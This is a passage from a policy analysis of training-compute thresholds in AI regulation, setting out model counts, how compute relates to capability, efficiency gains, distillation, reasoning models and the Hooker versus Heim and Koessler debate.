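Actual progress was less regular. A steady fivefold annual increase from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, would have reached 10^26 operations about a year later. But the first model in Epoch's data to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025 and trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations. That was nearly 22 times as much as GPT-4 in 23 months, or almost exactly fivefold a year, but the increase came as a jump well past the threshold.

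xAI released Grok-3 about a month after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes a frontier training run lasts about 100 days, based partly on Grok-3, so xAI probably started training while the order was still in force. The company might have had to report to the government, but Trump revoked the order before the public release of any model known to exceed its threshold.

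### How many models have crossed

In December 2023, Hacker could think of at most four models above 10^25. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts roughly two new ones a month during 2024. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33, from a dozen developers, and couldn't confidently rule out another 22. Clark's prediction appeared to be coming true, although some of the listed models may not be available in the EU.

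Only two of the 33 entries, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch labels it speculative and thinks the true value was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Only nine of the 33 entries have estimates that Epoch considers high-precision.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26. Its researchers estimated the compute of the largest future training run from investment, hardware prices and training time. They assumed that other models would be distributed below it as they had been since 2010, and counted those above the threshold. The median projection was about 10 models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure falls to about 10 if investment stalls, and rises to about 80 if investment booms and spreads to more developers. *Trends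 in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

These numbers depend on what counts as a model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, whereas a law might count them separately. Epoch AI also includes only models that are notable for their performance, influence, use or cost. In 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 operations, and fewer than half of them were notable. As frontier models use more compute, a count of notable models will probably miss more and more of the models above 10^25.

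### How little is known about the models of 2026

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of July 2026 was still that of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, which xAI had released a year earlier. If the fivefold trend had continued, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10^27 by the end of 2026. Either growth has slowed, or developers have trained larger models without disclosing enough to estimate their compute, or both.

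There is some reason to expect a slowdown. An Epoch researcher told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 processors. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time and also needed them to serve users and run experiments. He thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" to tie up half of them for three months. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025, so 200,000 would now be about 12 per cent of the total. If all 1.7 million could work on one run, each at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, they would pass 10^25 operations in about four hours and 10^26 in less than two days.

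Outsiders can't settle the question with benchmark scores either. Epoch AI doesn't use its score-based method for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering, because their scores may relate to training compute differently. The method also overestimates training compute for newer models, since better algorithms raise scores without more compute. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts Epoch's data up to August 2026 and warns that figures for recent and undisclosed models remain uncertain. Given the hardware its developer owns, we can safely assume that a leading closed model of 2026 took more than 10^25 operations to train, but outsiders often can't tell whether it took 2 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^27.

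### What growing coverage does to the thresholds

A fixed threshold gradually stops identifying the most advanced models. If ten models counted as the most advanced in 2028, they would be between 3 and 10 per cent of the 103 to 306 models forecast to be above 10^25. The real share might be somewhat higher, because the forecast includes old models that developers may have withdrawn, but crossing the threshold would still be a poor indicator that a model was among the best. Epoch AI concludes that governments will have to expand their capacity to supervise models or let the threshold change over time.

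A threshold that moved with the largest training run would cover far fewer models than a fixed one. Historically, about three notable models a year have used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and in Epoch AI's median scenario 11 a year do so by 2030, which is a manageable number for a regulator. But the threshold would depend on the compute of the largest run, which its developer may not have published. Developers of older models would also lose their duties as the threshold rose, even if those models were as dangerous as before.

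When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, 10^25 was about a fifth of the estimated training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model in the table above. The 10^26 threshold, which California and New York have kept, is a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. By that measure, it is no longer above the frontier, but about as far below it as Europe's threshold was in 2023.

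## How well does training compute predict capability?

Researchers have since tested several claims behind the three texts. Senator Wiener told his colleagues that models' average performance is predictably related to training compute, but that performance on individual tasks is less so. Recital 111 of the AI Act describes compute as an approximation of capabilities but states that thresholds should be strong predictors. All three texts also treat high general capability as a sign of possible danger.

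### Average performance

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that got half the questions right, after a correction for lucky guesses, would be expected to get 69 per cent right with ten times the compute.

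Compute accounted for only 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45 per cent among models from ten major developers. Compute, release date and developer together still left 47 per cent of the variation in the full sample unexplained. Among models from the same company, after allowing for compute and release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, the ratio was 186 to 1.

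The next table uses these gaps to estimate how often the model with more compute gets the higher score. The estimates are for two models from the same company and period, and assume that differences in efficiency follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Compute advantage | Chance of a higher MMLU-Pro score | Chance of a higher MATH Level 5 score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 63% | 59% |
| 10 times | 87% | 79% |
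| 100 times | 99% | 94% |

Training compute predicts capability well when one model used a hundred times as much as the other, but poorly when it used only twice as much. A model trained with 1.4 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold and one trained with 7 × 10^24 is below it, yet the model trained with less compute would be better at mathematics about 40 per cent of the time.

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. They took the best model at each end of their sample, Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and calculated how much of each one's predicted score came from compute. The figure doesn't measure how closely compute and scores match across a group of leading models, so it supports a compute threshold less than it seems to.

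The figure also relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 operations, eight times the largest training run known to Epoch AI. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, puts GPT-4.5 at ten times GPT-4's compute, or roughly 2 × 10^26 operations. With that lower estimate and the same fitted slope, compute explains about three quarters of the improvement between the two models. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute was the main driver when they left out the uncertain estimates.

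*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures general capability more broadly than a single exam can, by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the scores. Estimated capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Within Meta's Llama families, where the methods and data stayed much the same, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points on the paper's capability scale. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, so the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds corresponds to about eight months of progress.

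Ho and colleagues' capability scores also track the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In their fitted relationship, an increase of 0.39 points corresponds to tasks about four times as long. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts that loss falls by only about 0.05 between the two legal thresholds, so a seemingly small change in loss could come with a large change in what a model can do. This calculation is rough because it uses an average slope from three families of four models each, and most of those models were trained with well under 10^25 operations.

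Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found a correlation of 0.93 across 53 models between the index and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. So the index measures something that users notice too, although this comparison doesn't involve compute.

### Individual tasks

Wiener was right that performance on individual tasks is harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent). As models got better at predicting text, scores on the other tasks fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely, showed no trend, or rose and then fell.

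Small changes to an experiment could also change the pattern. Two research teams trained models on the same text and tested them on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. One team found that scores improved smoothly, and the other found that they went up and down. The teams had used different model designs and different numbers of answer choices. The models were also small, with 20 million to a billion parameters in one of the studies, so the figure of 39 per cent may not hold for models trained with around 10^25 operations.

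Irregular patterns can sometimes be forecast. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) predicted accuracy on 66 tasks. The usual S-shaped curves were off by an average of 3.56 percentage points, and a neural network trained on the records of earlier models reduced the error to 1.99. These forecasts are useful to a developer but less reassuring to an official worried about one skill, such as designing a pathogen, because the error on that skill can be large even when the average is low.

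Some of the uncertainty comes from differences in training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss corresponds closely to capability across different model sizes and designs, provided the pre-training data is the same. Regulators can't rely on that condition because they compare companies that use different data, most of it secret.

Companies also prioritize different skills. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, than their general capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. A company that concentrates on programming might therefore produce a model that is better at hacking than its training compute or average scores would predict.

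### From capability to hazard

Developers rarely publish both a model's training compute and a careful test of whether the model helps people do harm. Meta published both for Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. It reported in 2024 that volunteers using the model did not do significantly better at hacking exercises, or at planning a chemical or biological attack, than with only the internet.

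Anthropic got a more worrying result from Claude Opus 4, one of the first models with estimated training compute above 10^26. In a trial Anthropic described when it released the model in May 2025, participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Plans written with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those written with only the internet, and plans written with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 1.7 times as high. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make such weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5 that August, though it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

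These results support Wiener's argument that models above the American threshold of 10^26 operations would be worth testing, but they do not show that danger begins there. Epoch's estimate for Opus 4 is so uncertain that the model may be below that threshold. Training methods also improved between Meta's test and Anthropic's, and the two companies tested different things. By 2026 American officials were worried about the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that skill came from scale without a figure for the model's training compute.

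Hazardous capabilities have also appeared in models trained with far less compute than any threshold in the three texts. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported changing a drug-design model to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours on an ordinary company server, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Proposing a molecule is much easier than making it, and nobody made these. But the experiment shows that a specialised model can have a worrying ability with very little compute, as Newsom argued when he vetoed SB 1047.

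Compute thresholds can also raise false alarms in biology. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, notes that the protein model xTrimoPGLM used about six times Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. She saw no sign that models like it posed a clearly different risk from earlier ones.

### How far does 10^25 drift in three years?

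Ho and colleagues used a simple equation to estimate how fast better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability:

C = k ln F + b

Within the Llama families, capability scores rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, with methods staying the same. Among the leading models, better methods raised scores by about 0.297 a year. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

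The estimate depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models give a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and Ho and colleagues' full range is 1 to 50. When they estimated k from every model with known compute, they got a yearly gain of 2.7 to 3.5 times. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have more compute and better methods, so the calculation counts some of the improvement from better methods as an effect of compute. An earlier study, led by Ho in 2024, found that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year.

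Progress looks faster when researchers pick one level of capability and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. Ho and colleagues did this for ten levels and found yearly gains of between 2 and 400 times, with a median of about 10. Mertens and colleagues tracked a low MMLU-Pro score that models had already reached by January 2023. Among the major developers, the compute needed for that score had fallen fiftyfold by March 2025, or at least sixfold a year. When they included small developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold. Catching up with an existing model is probably easier than building the first one, because later developers know what is possible and can often copy the methods.

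The next table divides 10^25 by three years of these gains, from the agreement on the EU threshold in December 2023 to December 2026.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Compute that matches 10^25 after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slope from all models | 2.7 times | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| The 2024 study of loss | 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 |
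| Ho and colleagues, median for catching up | 10 times | 1.0 × 10^22 |

The last row is hard to believe for a broad set of skills. With 10^22 operations, a developer could train a model with a billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens, and it would be surprising if that model matched the best of 2023 at everything. The estimates assume that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2023 falls about twentyfold. At the main estimate, it falls below 10^23 operations, the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model.

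Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in December 2026 would match one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 in December 2023. Wiener had described models of that size as untested.

Efficiency gains barely affect how well a compute threshold identifies the leading models of a given year. When better methods reach every developer, the one with the most compute keeps the same advantage. But a fixed threshold can't represent the same capability year after year, because efficiency gains let developers reach that capability with less compute.

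By 2026, so many models have crossed the fixed European threshold that it no longer singles out the leaders. It is also too high to reliably cover models with 2023-level capabilities, which can now be trained with less compute. Raising the threshold would help with the first problem but worsen the second.

Regulators could instead use "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for the efficiency of its methods. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. The result depends on which estimate of efficiency gains a regulator uses. After three years, assuming sixfold yearly gains would give a model eight times as much effective compute as assuming threefold gains.

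### Distillation

A small model distilled from a larger one learns from text that is usually cleaner and more instructive than text from the internet, so it learns more from each token. It also benefits from the larger model's training compute, which the European rules don't count.

The fiftyfold saving among major developers in Mertens and colleagues' study is the difference between Google's Flan UL2, trained with about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, trained with about 2.5 × 10^21. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller version to imitate it. Nvidia had trained this parent model on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^23 operations by the formula 6ND. If the parent's compute counts, Minitron took more compute than Flan UL2 and the saving disappears.

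Counting all of the parent's training compute toward Minitron would be harsh, since Nvidia could use the same parent to make many small models. But a company with no access to the parent couldn't have made Minitron with so little compute. Distillation therefore weakens a threshold most when a strong parent model is widely available.

Distillation doesn't explain all of the efficiency gains. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main estimate, and including them lowered the yearly gain from sixfold to about fivefold. However, they warn that developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

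### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

Reinforcement learning after pre-training can change a model's abilities while adding little to its training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek took its V3 model, pre-trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and rewarded it for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, learned to write out long chains of reasoning and check its own work. Its success rate on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek's figures imply that the reinforcement learning took about 4 per cent as many processor hours as pre-training.

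A developer or user can then improve the results again without more training. DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the success rate to 86.7 per cent. The model and its training compute stayed the same, but answering took about 64 times as much computation, and the European rules don't count the extra.

DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests in January 2025. Its pre-training compute was about a third of the European threshold, and on DeepSeek's figures, reinforcement learning added far too little to bring the total up to the threshold. The presumption alone would therefore not have covered R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of the time.

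OpenAI's models show the same change at a larger scale. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI's focus on improving the model after pre-training. Earlier GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training.

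GPT-5 was nevertheless much more capable. Ho and colleagues give it a capability score of 2.65 in its high-effort setting, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. GPT-5 also scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, which was released about a month earlier and used roughly five times as much training compute. Since Epoch puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations, GPT-5 would be at about 10^26, too close to the American threshold for outsiders to tell which side it is on. A threshold of 1.5 × 10^26 would probably have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

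Pre-training still worked, however. tmychow used Meta's eight Llama 3 models to predict how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be, and GPT-4.5 did at least that well. Researchers had found cheaper ways to improve performance. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had worked out how to expand the later stages of training productively.

Epoch's comparison also covers only the final training run. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, counting experiments. A company may therefore need a lot of compute to discover a method that lets it train the next model with less.

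### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, argued in July 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She reasoned that to set a threshold properly, officials must know roughly when a particular danger will appear as models grow. Researchers can use scaling laws to forecast loss, but they have a poor record of forecasting specific abilities. Officials therefore can't tell whether a threshold is so low that it covers too many harmless models or so high that it becomes "decorative".

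She also argued that compute leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous. Two models with the same training compute fall on the same side of a compute threshold, even if only one developer has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests. A user could also make a model more dangerous without adding to its training compute, by giving it a search tool or pasting a long document of sensitive biological data into its prompt.

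Hooker's evidence that small models often beat large ones is weaker than it looks, because she mostly compares parameter counts, while the laws use training compute. She notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute. Llama still performed better with less compute, which supports her point, though less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

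She also went too far when she wrote that no policy had justified its threshold. The Commission had said in December 2023 that 10^25 captured the most advanced models of the time, but that doesn't explain why those models were dangerous, which is what she was asking.

Much of the later evidence supports her. Lourie and colleagues found that simple forecasts often fail for individual tasks, and GPT-5 shows that the best model need not be the one trained with the most compute. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece published by Transformer, had defended thresholds partly by arguing that frontier models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That argument was reasonable when GPT-4 was the leading example, but it now has exceptions.

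The evidence doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Compute was still the largest single factor Mertens and colleagues identified, and a model trained with a hundred times more compute than another is very likely to be more capable. Hooker herself wanted to keep compute as one part of an index of risk.

### Heim and Koessler's case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of Hooker's facts but dispute her conclusion. They argue that she judged thresholds as a measure of risk, when regulators mainly need them to decide which models to examine. For that purpose, a threshold only has to exclude the many models that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Regulators can then test the rest and lift any precautions that prove unnecessary.

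They point out that governments already use crude measures in this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. Officials use that number to decide which companies to examine first, although reaching it does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

The best argument for compute thresholds is still that a developer knows how much compute it will use before training a model, when it has no test results or user numbers. Later research on efficiency and distillation doesn't change this, nor would a better benchmark.

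But the defence works only if the filter misses few dangerous models. A test can correct the mistake when the filter catches a harmless model, but a dangerous model that it misses may never be tested. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they would leave some of those to other laws. DeepSeek-R1 is a harder case for them because it was a general model near the frontier, not an obscure specialised one.

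Heim and Koessler also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but OpenAI released its first reasoning model within months of their paper. Ho and colleagues estimate that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute also looks worse now. One of their reasons was that fine-tuning runs are small, but OpenAI's work on GPT-5 suggests that later training can matter a great deal.

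Hooker proposes instead a threshold that moves automatically. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index that included tests for the dangers they cared about. This would keep the workload manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* has a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and a tenth of those would be about 17. The close match between Epoch's index and users' votes suggests that the part of such an index measuring general capability is feasible. But developers couldn't know before training whether their models would make the list, and older models would drop off it even if they were still dangerous, as they would under any threshold that rises with the frontier.

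According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics processor are a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. Such models are usually trained with far less compute than the thresholds. A model with 30 billion parameters, for example, would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. If a dangerous ability appears first in a large model and officials find it because of a compute threshold, they may have about a year to prepare before people can run something similar at home.
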